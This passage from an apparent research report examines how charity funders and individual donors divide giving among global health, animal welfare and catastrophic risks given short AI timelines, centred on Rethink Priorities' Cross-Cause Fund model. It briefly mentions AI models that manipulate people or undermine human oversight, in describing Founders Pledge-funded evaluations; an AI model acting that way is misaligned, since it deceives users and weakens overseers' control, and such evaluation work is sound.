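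Sentinel Bio, a fund that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, scores about 10³¹ in the same example. Preventing extinction would allow all future generations to live, which the model values at around 10³² years of life. Benefits more than 500 years away count for only a tenth of their value in the example, but they still far outweigh all other benefits.

The Cross-Cause Fund used 14 worldviews at launch, each with a credence, which is how strongly Rethink Priorities believes it. Five of them, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

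### From scores to a budget

The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million, $2 million at a time. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, to account for diminishing returns. It repeats this process for each of nine aggregation methods, which are ways of combining worldviews that disagree. Rethink Priorities gave each method a credence too, and used those credences as weights to average the nine budgets.

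The method used to combine worldviews can greatly change the allocation. In one published example, a risk-neutral worldview with 20% credence favours Sentinel Bio, while a more sceptical one with 80% favours GiveWell. One method divides $10 million by credence, so GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Another averages the scores first and gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, because its score under the risk-neutral worldview is extremely large.

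The table shows the split recommended at launch. The shares for catastrophic risks and global health are estimates based on a reader's August comment that animals got 2.5 times as much as human welfare.

| Cause | Share | Funds |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 46% | EA Animal Welfare Fund (13%); the Navigation Fund's general farm animal and cage-free funds (33% together) |
| Catastrophic risks | About 36% | Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI safety and nuclear weapons policy; Sentinel Bio |
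| Global health | About 18% | GiveWell's All Grants Fund; Lead Exposure Action Fund |

Rethink Priorities says on the home page of its *Cross-Cause Fund* that it is less confident about how to divide money among the three catastrophic-risk funds than about the other splits.

Coefficient Giving split its 2025 budget very differently from the Cross-Cause Fund, with about half for catastrophic risks and only a tenth for animals. The two splits aren't directly comparable, because the Cross-Cause Fund's is for $200 million on top of what other donors already give. If animal charities are short of money, they could deserve a large share of that $200 million and still a modest share of all giving.

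So far the fund is much smaller than the model assumes. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the fund gave out more than $700,000 in its first round, following the recommended split. That is less than half of one $2 million step in the model, so under a single worldview all of it would normally go to the best fund. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* defends the split by treating each gift as part of a "megadonor", which has to consider what happens as the best funds fill up. This justifies splitting $700,000 only if much more money follows, though a donor who gives weight to several worldviews has another reason to split it.

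The model doesn't determine how fast donors should spend. Rethink Priorities thinks AI could plausibly become transformative within the coming decade, and its rough advice is to give at least 2–8% over the whole period before that happens. It suggests that donors give more now if they are concerned about AI safety or think transformative AI is unlikely within ten years.

### What a 40% cut does

Soon after the launch, commenter Chris Leong questioned giving 46% to ordinary animal welfare work when AI was progressing so fast. Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, replied that the model already cut the cost-effectiveness of all non-AI work by 40%. He thought that discount covered both the risk of an AI catastrophe and the chance that AI makes current charities' work pointless.

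Davis described the 40% as an approximation not based on a rigorous model. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He hoped to replace it with an estimate from a formal survey or a structured expert panel.

A 40% cut multiplies every non-AI score by 0.6. Another fund therefore has to start out 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as good as an AI fund to tie with it. With a 90% cut, it would have to start out ten times as good.

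Davis said the exact discount made little difference. Raising it from 40% to 90% left animal welfare's share about the same and didn't give AI safety much more. He attributed this to how diminishing returns, attitudes to risk and the combination of worldviews interact.

Diminishing returns can explain only part of it. Suppose the AI fund would get 20% of the budget under a single worldview, and returns are logarithmic (η = 1). Cutting every other fund's score by 40% raises the AI fund's share only to 29%, but a 90% cut raises it to 71%. For such a large cut to have little effect, the AI fund must run out of good grants quickly, or most of the budget must depend on worldviews under which the AI fund can't compete.

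The published example shows how the second explanation could work. It applies no AI-risk discount, so the effect of one is easy to calculate.

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | After a 40% cut | After a 90% cut | Upside-sceptical score, no cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | 6.7 × 10³⁰ | 1.12 × 10³⁰ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | 6.7 × 10³⁰ | 1.11 × 10³⁰ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
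| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 12,014 | 2,002 | 19,796 |

Under the risk-neutral profile, Sentinel Bio starts out about ten times as good as the AI fund. It is still six times as good after a 40% cut, and even after a 90% cut it is very slightly ahead for the first grant. GiveWell is far behind before any cut.

The upside-sceptical profile gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, rapidly less above that, and none beyond the 99.9th. Nearly all the expected value of the catastrophic-risk funds comes from these rare successes. Without them, the average outcome is harmful, because the model allows for grants that backfire. The AI fund scores lowest. Discounting GiveWell's score can't push it below a negative score, so the discount doesn't change where this worldview's money goes.

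Another example divides $100 million among three groups of worldviews in proportion to the credence in each. A risk-neutral group focused on the long-term future gets 45%, a group that values animals gets 40% and a group focused on GiveWell gets 15%. The last two use the upside-sceptical profile. Even an AI-risk discount high enough to turn the first group entirely towards AI safety would move only $45 million, and the animal funds would keep their $40 million.

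The discount should matter more where scores are closer together. Scores could be closer in the five worldviews that exclude benefits more than 100 years away, because this removes the astronomical numbers. A factor of 1.67 might then determine which fund ranks first.

Davis also reported that the 90% discount reduced the total for catastrophic risks, which is odd for a change meant to reflect greater danger from AI. He suggested that the total fell because the discount also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. But it applies equally to bednets and hen campaigns, so under any one worldview it shouldn't make those look better than pandemic work. The fall probably comes from how the model combines worldviews.

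### Has anyone tested Davis's claim?

Rethink Priorities doesn't seem to have published a full test of how the discount affects the split. Laura Duffy, one of its researchers, said in May that a detailed sensitivity analysis would come out soon, and in November the organisation was still telling readers to check back. The published example supports Davis's explanation, but it uses older data and far fewer worldviews than the fund does.

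Donors could vary the discount themselves in Donor Compass, where 0% meant no adjustment and 100% meant that only AI work had value. One user, commenting on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, found the question baffling because 0% seemed at first to mean placing no value on reducing AI risk. The user also couldn't tell what 20% or 50% would mean, or why the model needed an extra adjustment for something they thought it should already include.

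That last complaint points to a limit of Davis's test. Beliefs about AI also affect the model through the AI fund's score, which depends on how much extinction risk comes from AI and how far grants can reduce it. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that small changes in how it divides extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift significant parts of the allocation. In the March data, multiplying the AI fund's risk-neutral score by just over ten would put the fund first. Someone who becomes convinced that transformative AI is five years away might well raise both that score and the discount. The split could therefore respond strongly to AI timelines even if it barely responds to the discount.

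### One discount for every fund

The launch version applied the same 40% cut to benefits arriving next year as to those arriving in 2060. But in the March data, 90% of GiveWell's life-saving benefit comes within five years, presumably because the model counts the benefit when the death is prevented. Even if transformative AI cancelled all later benefits, this part of GiveWell's score would fall by only about 16% under Ord's forecast. A 40% fall would require a 50% chance of transformative AI in less than four years.

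The single cut also treats extinction and obsolescence the same. Suppose there is a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in ten years. Saving a child who has 60 years left to live loses 33% of its expected value if that AI would kill everyone, but nothing if it would end poverty and disease. A vaccine that won't be ready for 15 years loses 40% in both cases, because by then either nobody is left to protect or the vaccine is no longer needed.

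So 40% may be about right for slow research, or for all health work if most of the danger is extinction. It is too high for bednets if the main possibility is that AI makes aid unnecessary.

A discount also can't represent the ways AI might make a charity more effective. Davis noted that AI could make it much cheaper to monitor animals' welfare, and that the animal funds can change what they support as AI advances. Leong expected organisations to adapt more slowly, and thought people working on pandemics could move to new problems more easily than people working on animals. Davis agreed this was possible, and added that some AI catastrophes could involve engineered pathogens, in which case stockpiles of protective equipment might reduce AI risk directly. That would be a reason to give pandemic work a smaller discount.

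Davis thought that separating these effects and accounting for their timing could matter more than replacing 40% with a better number. Rethink Priorities has since made much of that change. By November, its model had a separate AI multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective. The model handles extinction separately, and its worldviews can also discount later benefits to account for effects that fade. It now has six aggregation methods, down from nine.

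The new version addresses most of the objections to a blanket cut, but each fund still has only one multiplier. For GiveWell's fund, that multiplier has to cover both bednets and slower work on health systems. The Cross-Cause Fund's own allocation also uses the same multipliers for every worldview, so disagreement about how AI will affect charities has to be settled before the worldviews are combined. Donors who disagree with the result have to enter their own numbers in Donor Compass.

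### Who chose the inputs?

Nick Laing, a commenter who favours global health, was more concerned about who had chosen the model's numbers than about any single number. He asked the AI model Claude to summarise the interests of the researchers on Rethink Priorities' website, and the summary showed a strong lean towards animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Laing said half of the researchers had been strong advocates for animal work, and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He thought the work was high quality, but that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices could still reflect its makers' leanings.

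Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, was unbiased on this question, which was why his published its assumptions. He said the researchers Laing had listed weren't the main contributors. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, had started out in global health research. Davis, who had chosen some of the inputs himself, including the aggregation methods, had previously started a global health charity and managed an animal welfare fund. He also said that people from all three causes had complained that the organisation favoured the others.

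He asked critics to identify specific inputs that were wrong. Laing answered that this changed the subject, because the people making so many judgements are also a fair topic. He compared the problem to economics, where excellent researchers such as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman often reached opposite conclusions. He also said that Rethink Priorities rarely seemed to change its mind in response to criticism. Davis apologised if the organisation had come across that way, and cited his exchange with Leong about the AI-risk discount as a counterexample.

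Both have a point. Someone who suspects that the animal weights are too high can change them in Donor Compass and see how the results change, which is much better evidence than a researcher's background. This works less well for the original AI-risk discount because Davis hasn't published whom he asked or what they answered. Outsiders can try another number, but they can't judge how he arrived at 40%.

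Financial ties are another possible source of bias. Seven of the eight funds, all except Sentinel Bio, belong to organisations that have given Rethink Priorities grants or paid it for research. Rethink Priorities discloses these ties and says that none of the organisations helped choose the funds.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, took the approach Davis preferred. After the first distribution, he asked on the forum version of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* how Duffy had estimated that campaigns against cages help 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar. Duffy found a typo and corrected the upper figure to 29. The estimate combined a charity evaluator's range of 2 to 44 hens with a campaign group's own figure of 2. Duffy had multiplied the group's figure by 6 to 15 because campaigns speed up change, then cut the result by 70% because new spending probably achieves less than past spending. The top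 of the corrected range is about eight times the bottom, a much bigger difference than the factor of 1.67 from the AI-risk discount.

Grilo's larger objection was that the model needs an estimate of what the next dollar achieves, while both sources measured the average result of past spending. Duffy agreed that the next dollar was what mattered, but said past averages were the best estimates available for the first version.

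## What are individual donors told about splitting their giving?

Many people split their giving between charities, and some advisers encourage them to, although diminishing returns are not a reason to split a gift as small as $1,000. Few of those advisers say what a donor should do differently if transformative AI may arrive soon.

### Bundles for people who can't decide

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge a share of their income, often 10%, to effective charities, and almost 13,000 people have taken one of its pledges. Its *Donation platform* lists nine recommended charities and funds for 2026. For people who can't choose between causes, its *All Causes Bundle* divides a donation among three funds, one each for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The donor sets the shares. The examples are an equal split and a 50/25/25 split, and neither relates to AI timelines.

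High Impact Athletes, a charity that encourages athletes to donate, recommends starting with an even split. Its *Our Causes* presents this as a way to give without making any decisions. The table shows where $1,000 would go under the two even splits and under Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund.

| Option | Global health and poverty | Animal welfare | Catastrophic risks, including AI | Other causes |
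|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can, equal split | $333 | $333 | $333 | $0 |
| High Impact Athletes | $200 | $200 | $0 | $600 (climate, gender-based violence, mental health) |
| Cross-Cause Fund at launch | About $180 | $460 | About $360 | $0 |

Donors who accept a default because they can't decide are also accepting someone else's view of how much AI risk matters.

### Which advisers mention AI timelines?

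Giving What We Can says very little about AI timelines. It recommends its global health fund, which passes all its money to GiveWell, to people who think they can do the most good by helping people alive today. It doesn't discuss whether AI might change that judgement. It comes closer to discussing timelines when it describes a new AI fund, warning that AI may soon match or exceed people at most cognitive work.

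Effective Altruism Funds opened that fund in August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that AI work needs a surge of money like the one Coefficient Giving gave GiveWell. According to Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund*, donors can support the fund through Giving What We Can's platform, but the organization won't recommend the fund until there are grants to review, probably in early 2027. This is reasonable caution about a new team, but donors who think AI could replace a company's whole research staff in 2027 may not want to wait.

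Founders Pledge is much more explicit about timelines. Its guide for philanthropists, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), predicted general, highly capable AI within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Founders Pledge expects AI that can help people make catastrophic bioweapons, or that can undermine human oversight, to arrive over the next few years. Of the about $1.2 million in grants the report describes, $700,000 paid for tests of whether AI models manipulate people, so that the European Union's AI Office could use them when its enforcement powers began in August.

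Founders Pledge also has a fund for donors with the opposite view of timing, the *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It has about $3.2 million invested and may wait decades or even centuries to spend most of it. It makes one small grant a year for practice, and in 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, partly for research relevant to AI timelines. The fund plans to spend more when an extraordinary need or opportunity arises. Someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038 could reasonably think that such a need or opportunity already exists.

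Founders Pledge doesn't seem to recommend a standard split between its funds. Its donors favour global health. Founders Pledge reports that its global health programme received $124.9 million in 2025, while its catastrophic-risks programme received $10.8 million, nearly four times as much as the year before. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* shows that its main catastrophic-risks fund took in $8.3 million in 2025 but granted only $1.7 million, partly because much of the money arrived late in the year.

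Foreign aid cuts have also shaped what donors are told. Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save, which directs donors to charities that fight extreme poverty, raised more than $13 million for evidence-backed charities as governments reduced aid, according to Founders Pledge's *Latest news*.

Longview Philanthropy, which specialises in AI and nuclear weapons, offers different options to small and large donors but doesn't recommend a split across wider causes. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund* was open to anyone. More than 2,000 people gave to it over four years, and it granted about $3.5 million. Longview closed the fund to new donations in 2026 because running a public fund took a lot of attention and Longview's strength was advising major donors. It now sends small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, which it hasn't evaluated in depth. People with more than $100,000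 to give can ask about Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, which raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million. Longview's descriptions of these funds don't mention AI timelines.

Coefficient Giving's staff publish suggestions for individual donors each December. The latest list (Coefficient Giving, 2025) has one suggestion in each of seven fields, including GiveWell for global health and METR for AI. The staff recommend METR for its research and its influence on AI companies' safety policies. They note that METR takes no money from those companies, although it competes with them for staff. They don't mention AI timelines or suggest how to divide money between fields. Each suggestion is meant to be a strong option in its field, and the person making it may not think it is the best choice overall.

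Advisers say more about how quickly to give. In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, Allardice and Goldberg (2026) urge people made rich by AI not to leave their money in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but no deadline for choosing a charity. Goldberg is president of Founders Pledge, and Allardice runs GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. They worry that delay will become permanent, and they don't mention AI timelines. About a quarter of the money in American donor-advised funds goes out each year, though much of that only moves to other donor-advised funds. On average, this is about as fast as donors with short timelines should give according to some models, so the bigger problem is the accounts that pay out nothing.

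### Valuing a lifetime of gifts

Giving What We Can includes the distant future when it estimates its own impact, because much of that impact comes from gifts its members haven't made yet. It discounts later gifts by 3.5% a year in its best-guess estimate and by 5% in its conservative one. When a forum user, Phib, asked whether such estimates allowed for existential risk, a member of the organization's research team answered that they had followed the British government's guidance for public spending, choosing a rate they could easily justify over a more thorough calculation.

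The researcher calculated that Ord's older estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century came to only about 0.2% a year. But transformative AI could also make later gifts less useful without a catastrophe, and Ord's 2026 forecast for its arrival implies 5.6% a year. For a new member who will make 30 equal yearly gifts starting next year, raising the discount rate from 3.5% to 5% lowers the gifts' total value by 16%. Adding 5.6 percentage points to the 3.5% lowers it by 45%, on the extreme assumption that gifts become useless once transformative AI arrives.

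Speaking personally, the researcher was unsure what the possibility of transformative AI should mean for Giving What We Can, but didn't want the organization to focus on a single cause such as AI. The researcher also pointed out that a high risk could be offset if donors keep finding better charities. Even if Giving What We Can kept the same causes, short timelines would give it more reason to encourage members to give now and less reason to recruit students who will do most of their giving in the 2050s.

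### Advice after the $1 billion commitment

When Coefficient Giving committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, GiveWell's other donors had to consider whether their money was still needed. Lewars, the adviser who wanted several new funders of Coefficient's size, thought the answer depended on how much they gave. People giving thousands of dollars could keep giving as before, because grants at 6 times GiveWell's benchmark are still among the best an ordinary donor can find. People giving millions would probably do more good by building other organisations that could help use the money expected from new donors. Lewars again disclosed a conflict of interest from managing the Mid-Stage Global Health Fund.

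GiveWell's $276 million grant for bednets prompted a second round of advice. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argued that the Against Malaria Foundation could still use more money. The grant scored roughly 16x, so even if the charity's next project scored only 12x, it would be at twice GiveWell's bar. Lewars thought large donors should give more attention to how long GiveWell would take to spend their money and watch whether its unspent funds grow.

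At the yearly chance of transformative AI implied by Ord's forecast, waiting a year reduces a gift's expected value by at most about 6%. Building a new organisation takes longer, and if it needs four years before it can use large sums well, there is about a 21% chance that transformative AI arrives first. Short timelines are therefore a greater risk for donors who follow Lewars's advice to people giving millions than for those who simply give to GiveWell.

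In a comment on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, Lewars's firm went further, suggesting that all of GiveWell's other donors could support other organisations this year and return next year if GiveWell needed them. Another commenter objected that this treated GiveWell's grantmaking as fixed, when more donations might let it make more grants. GiveWell took in far more than it directed in its 2025 reporting year and will probably do so again in 2026, so extra money may not lead to many extra grants right away. GiveWell still asks for donations and has promised to tell donors if it comes to think they have more effective options.

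### A family that gave 81%

Jeff Kaufman and his wife Julia had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they gave 81%, or about $142,000, and took $72,000 from their savings to help pay for it. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) gives two reasons for giving more. He thinks people who have made money from AI will probably give more soon, so donations now can help set up organisations to use that money. More importantly, he thinks transformative AI is coming very quickly and wants to help it go well while he still can.

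Kaufman thinks his family's long-term savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well. The savings will give them a better life only if AI matters much less than he expects. He puts the chance that the world changes substantially by 2028 at about 55%, made up of 10% for disaster, 10% for a very good outcome and 35% for something strange that isn't clearly good. Two years earlier, he put the chance of major upheaval over the following two years at about 10%. He warns readers not to put much weight on the new numbers.

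The 35% is the hardest part to plan for because it could include a world where AI takes most jobs and savings matter more than ever. Kaufman says the largest risk to his plan is a bad future short of extinction, but he doubts that moderately higher savings would make much difference in that case.

He also has more protection than most people. If the couple paid off their house, they would have about $1 million left. Kaufman assumes they could safely withdraw 4% of that each year, which with rent from tenants would give them around $100,000 a year. At that rate, someone with $50,000 could withdraw only $2,000. One reader of the forum version of Kaufman's post, who had much smaller retirement savings, found it slightly worrying and considered building a more solid retirement plan instead of giving more.

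The couple's net worth rose by 18% after inflation that year because their retirement investments did well. Kaufman now thinks they should stop adding to their retirement accounts too, so they can give more.

Kaufman has also changed what he funds. He works at SecureBio on an early warning system for engineered pandemics, and for a while he gave up 75% of his salary there. He stopped because he wanted more choice over where the money went. He has recently favoured political donations, and his donation list includes $7,000 to a candidate in Colorado in March 2026. Individuals can give to political campaigns, but American charitable foundations, including Coefficient's main partner, can't.

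### A biologist with a pledge

ScienceMon, the biologist who asked in 2025 whether short AI timelines call for giving sooner, was in a more ordinary position. They were in their 30s, had taken Giving What We Can's pledge, and felt they had neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction to work on AI safety. They were asking how quickly to give within global health.

Salaried donors can't give money they haven't earned yet, but they can give a larger share of their income in the early years. If a donor with a steady income plans to give 10% of it every year for 20 years, and each year brings a 5.6% chance that money becomes useless, they can expect to give about 61% of the planned total in time. Giving 20% for the first ten years and nothing afterwards raises that to 78%. Dickens recommends redoing this calculation before each donation, because every year without transformative AI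 changes the forecast.

Those who replied disagreed about whether donors should hurry. Cook thought more aggressive giving made sense because the most likely result of AGI was that humans would lose control or die out. Maresca pointed out that even if AI went well for people, it might not go well for animals, so a donor who cared about animals could have good reason to save.

Wagner said the earlier criticism of pouring money into quick relief was aimed at very large funders, and that anyone giving to effective global health charities was doing something admirable. Wagner thought splitting money equally between global health and AI safety was slightly better than choosing one, but still frustrating. Wagner preferred to look for work in between, such as reforming clinical trials so that medicines designed with AI reach patients sooner, or helping poor countries adopt better economic policies.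 But Wagner wasn't sure any of these options would be highly effective, and a donor with a few thousand dollars would struggle to find out.

ScienceMon's career already depends on fairly long timelines, because cures for chronic lung disease may take many years to develop. This is another reason for them to favour quick results in their giving.

### When a small donor might split

Uncertainty about AI timelines is a weak reason to split a small gift. Moral uncertainty is a better one, because a donor who can't compare hens with children, or future generations with people alive today, may prefer to give something to each cause.

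Splitting can also keep people giving. Suppose a donor sends 30% of each year's gift to a favourite cause that does half as much good per dollar as the best one. The donor does 15% less good each year, but does more good overall if the split keeps them giving for more than 20 years when they would otherwise have stopped after 17.

Staff at charitable funders often split their own donations. Coefficient Giving (2025) published the plans of 13 employees, none of whom mentioned AI timelines, though none worked on its AI safety teams. Melanie Basnak gave 45% to GiveWell for its rigorous research, 45% to new charities to support them at pivotal moments, and 10% to GiveDirectly because she valued the reliability of cash. Olivia Larsen, who used to work at GiveWell, gave all her donations to one of its funds. A GiveWell employee gave about 10% of their donations to GiveWell's grants and about 20%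 to work on climate change.

Some gifts matter mainly as signals. Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient's farm animal programme, gives to many animal charities mostly to show moral support, because his own donations are tiny compared with the grants he oversees. A few dollars is enough to show support, so he can spread his money widely. Political donors may have to split their giving because American law limits how much one person can give to a federal candidate.

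Pooled funds let small donors benefit from splitting without doing it themselves. Managers combine many gifts into a sum large enough for diminishing returns to matter, and can pay for pilots and trials that never appeal to the public. Giving What We Can thinks funds are better than single charities for most donors. Pooling can delay gifts, however. For example, donations that Giving What We Can's global health fund received in January 2026 reached GiveWell only at the end of June. Even at the yearly chance implied by Ord's forecast, a six-month delay would reduce a gift's expected value by no more than about 3%.

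## Do funders still give too little weight to short timelines?

Critics say funders give too little weight to short timelines in all three budget decisions. Some say that too little money goes to AI risk. Others don't dispute the split between causes but object that health and animal programmes haven't planned for transformative AI. The newest complaint is about the pace of spending and is aimed mainly at the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company behind ChatGPT. A funder could be right about one of these decisions and wrong about another.

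### Is too little money going to AI risk?

Dalva opposed Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell because other causes seemed likely to do much more good over ten years. Those causes included biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology and new farming technology as well as AI, so the objection doesn't depend entirely on short timelines. The objection also assumes that the billion would come at those causes' expense. Dalva became much less opposed when another forum user replied that Coefficient probably had enough money to expand everything. Coefficient's plan to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety in the same year supports that reply.

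Coefficient could still have the proportions wrong. AI safety received about 35% of its giving in 2025. With logarithmic returns, the allocation formula gives AI safety that share if its weight is slightly more than half that of everything else combined. Doubling that weight because of short timelines would raise the share to 52%. Coefficient doesn't use this formula to set its shares, but nobody's estimates are good enough to rule out an error of a factor of two. Coefficient's and GiveWell's assessments of the same health grants differed by a factor of three.

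Some critics trace funders' neglect of short timelines to Open Philanthropy's old forecasts. In 2020 its researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. She based the requirement on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and got a median of around 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued the next year that such comparisons were no guide to when AI would arrive. He later complained that his criticism had made roughly no difference to Open Philanthropy.

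Defenders answer that in 2020 many people in effective altruism expected even later dates, so Cotra's report moved its readers towards shorter timelines. Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040 within two years. Kokotajlo put his own numbers into her model and got about 2030. He thought this showed the model was useful, but Yudkowsky thought a method that can produce such different dates mainly reflects its user's intuitions. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet show that the report's 2050 estimate was wrong, though Berger has admitted that people with short timelines predicted recent progress better than he did.

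It is also hard to know how much the forecast held back spending. Open Philanthropy planned to double its spending on catastrophic risks even after its losses in 2022, but the growth came late. Its funding for technical safety research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. If returns were logarithmic and equally good projects were available in both years, splitting the same total evenly between them would have done as much good as a 19% larger budget.

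The usual reply is that those projects weren't available, or that nobody had time to find them. Staff time probably was a limit, but approval procedures seem to have been part of the reason. After Coefficient's staff simplified them in 2026, they committed more in August alone than in all of 2025. If the August grants turn out well, critics will have a good argument that Coefficient could have moved faster in 2024, but if many fail, its earlier caution will look wiser.

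### Have other programmes planned for AI?

In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (January 2025), Häberli described a community divided into people who worked on AI safety and people who acted as if transformative AI weren't coming. Häberli asked people in global health and animal welfare whether their projects would still make sense if AI reshaped economies and governments within 10–15 years. Häberli thought projects that wouldn't were unlikely to be the best use of money, but didn't want everyone to switch to AI safety.

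Nineteen months later, Conrad thought little had changed. Funders outside AI were preparing well for new donors. They were planning very large projects, and their budgets were already rising. But they were doing much less about the technology making those donors rich. Conrad suspected that the prospect of money was more fun to discuss, and that some people didn't want to believe how strange things could get.

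Conrad compares this to the 2024 American election. Donald Trump had roughly a 50% chance of winning, but few health and climate funders prepared for it, and his government then dismantled much of the foreign aid and climate spending they relied on. The comparison has limits, because an election has a fixed date and two likely winners, whereas health funders disagree about when transformative AI will come and whether it would make their work more or less valuable.

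Conrad's main argument, based on expected value, is that grantmakers should make more of their ordinary grants robust to short timelines. They should also look outside their current strategies for projects that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as their funding bar requires if transformative AI comes soon. If a project achieves nothing unless transformative AI arrives within five years, it is worth funding at 10 times the bar when the chance of arrival by then is above 10%, and at 100 times the bar when it is above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey implies a chance of about 10%, and Ord gives about 20%.

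A funder can therefore accept the argument without sharing Conrad's timelines, but it needs projects that good, and Conrad gives no worked example of one. The shortage of fundable ideas is a more serious objection than doubt about the timelines. Conrad's other suggestions require little: reading more about AI, getting to know people who work on it, and using AI agents to do perhaps ten times as much background research on each grant.

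One of Häberli's commenters, Forumite, was more sceptical about the dates, arguing that market prices didn't imply transformative AI was coming soon and that clever people's bold forecasts had often failed, such as Paul Ehrlich's warnings about overpopulation. Häberli answered that visible trends in AI capabilities and investment had replaced abstract arguments as the main evidence. That answer is stronger now than it was in January 2025, but investors' enthusiasm is still weak evidence for transformative AI, because a company can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars without causing anything like an industrial revolution.

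A better defence of the existing programmes is that many already suit short timelines. Malaria and vaccination programmes together received about half the money GiveWell directed in its 2025 reporting year, and most of their benefits come quickly. Grilo made a similar point about animal welfare in reply to Häberli. He thought the Shrimp Welfare Project, which improves conditions for farmed shrimp, would remain extremely cost-effective even if the world were certain to end in ten years.

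The same forecast can support opposite plans for slower animal work. Another commenter said they would work on projects that help animals within five years if they didn't have a job in AI safety. Forumite suggested betting on futures with transformative AI instead, because persuading people to stop eating animals is so hard that futures without such AI look bleak anyway. According to a passage Will Aldred quoted in the discussion, conventional farming may disappear if people survive transformative AI, and the most important task for animals would then be to stop society from permanently adopting values that allow great suffering.

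The criticism is therefore fair for slow programmes, such as medical research, work to strengthen health systems and campaigns for new laws. GiveWell's discount rate doesn't seem to have changed, the Gates Foundation appears to have published no scenario based on AI timelines, and Coefficient's call for proposals offered only $10–30 million. Some funders may have done the analysis privately, but they have given donors little sign of it.

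A forum user called Dicentra found Conrad's position odd for a different reason, asking why someone who thinks transformative AI is probably a few years away would stay in alternative proteins. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider moving and had been thinking about it for months, but added that most know their own fields best and that an AI funder would usually do better to hire someone with years of experience in AI. Conrad conceded that staying while making these smaller changes might still be a form of denial.

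### Is the OpenAI Foundation giving too slowly?

OpenAI became a for-profit company in October 2025 under the control of its non-profit foundation. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). No other American charity has as many assets. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, but it had its new wealth for only two months of that year.

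In March 2026, Bret Taylor, chairman of the OpenAI Foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. This included early spending from a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI.

A day or so later, David Manheim (2026), in *$1 billion is not enough*, argued that the foundation should spend tens of billions a year. Manheim considered three futures and concluded that it should spend faster in each. If OpenAI keeps growing, the foundation's shares will gain more than it gives away, so it will accumulate wealth instead of distributing it. If the company builds AI that ends poverty and cures cancer, money saved until then will hardly matter. If AI is a bubble, the foundation should sell shares now while the price is high.

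The bubble case doesn't quite support that conclusion. It is a reason to sell OpenAI shares, but the foundation could invest the proceeds elsewhere and give them away over many years. Selling might also be hard. Manheim argues that if the foundation's sales made the price collapse, the company was never worth that much. But buyers may want a discount on tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares even if the company is sound. Other AI fortunes face a similar limit on selling. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of safety money depended on two companies' stock-market listings.

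Michael Townsend objected that if OpenAI keeps growing and its shares will be worth a hundred times as much in six years, many charities would rather have $10,000 then than $100 now. Manheim replied that giving $20 billion a year would use up only about 13% of the eventual fortune. The figure would be closer to 25% if each year's gift went out in January, but that would still leave most of the money. Manheim added that if $20 billion is hard to spend well today, $15 trillion would be much harder. As the two-period example showed, fast growth is also no reason to save a larger share when returns are logarithmic.

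Manheim used as a yardstick the US legal requirement that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which isn't a private foundation, but 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion. The 20-year model used for the Gates Foundation also gives 5% for a funder that ignores AI. With the yearly chance of transformative AI implied by Ord's forecast, the model gives about $14 billion in the first year. That is far above $1 billion and close to a figure Manheim said would be acceptable, $25 billion over two years.

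Häberli replied to Manheim that giving away billions well is hard, especially for a new foundation. Coefficient directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first passed $1 billion in a single year in 2025. Häberli suggested that the OpenAI Foundation publicly commit to giving 5% of its assets a year by 2028. Starting from $1 billion in 2026, it would have to almost triple its giving in both 2027 and 2028.

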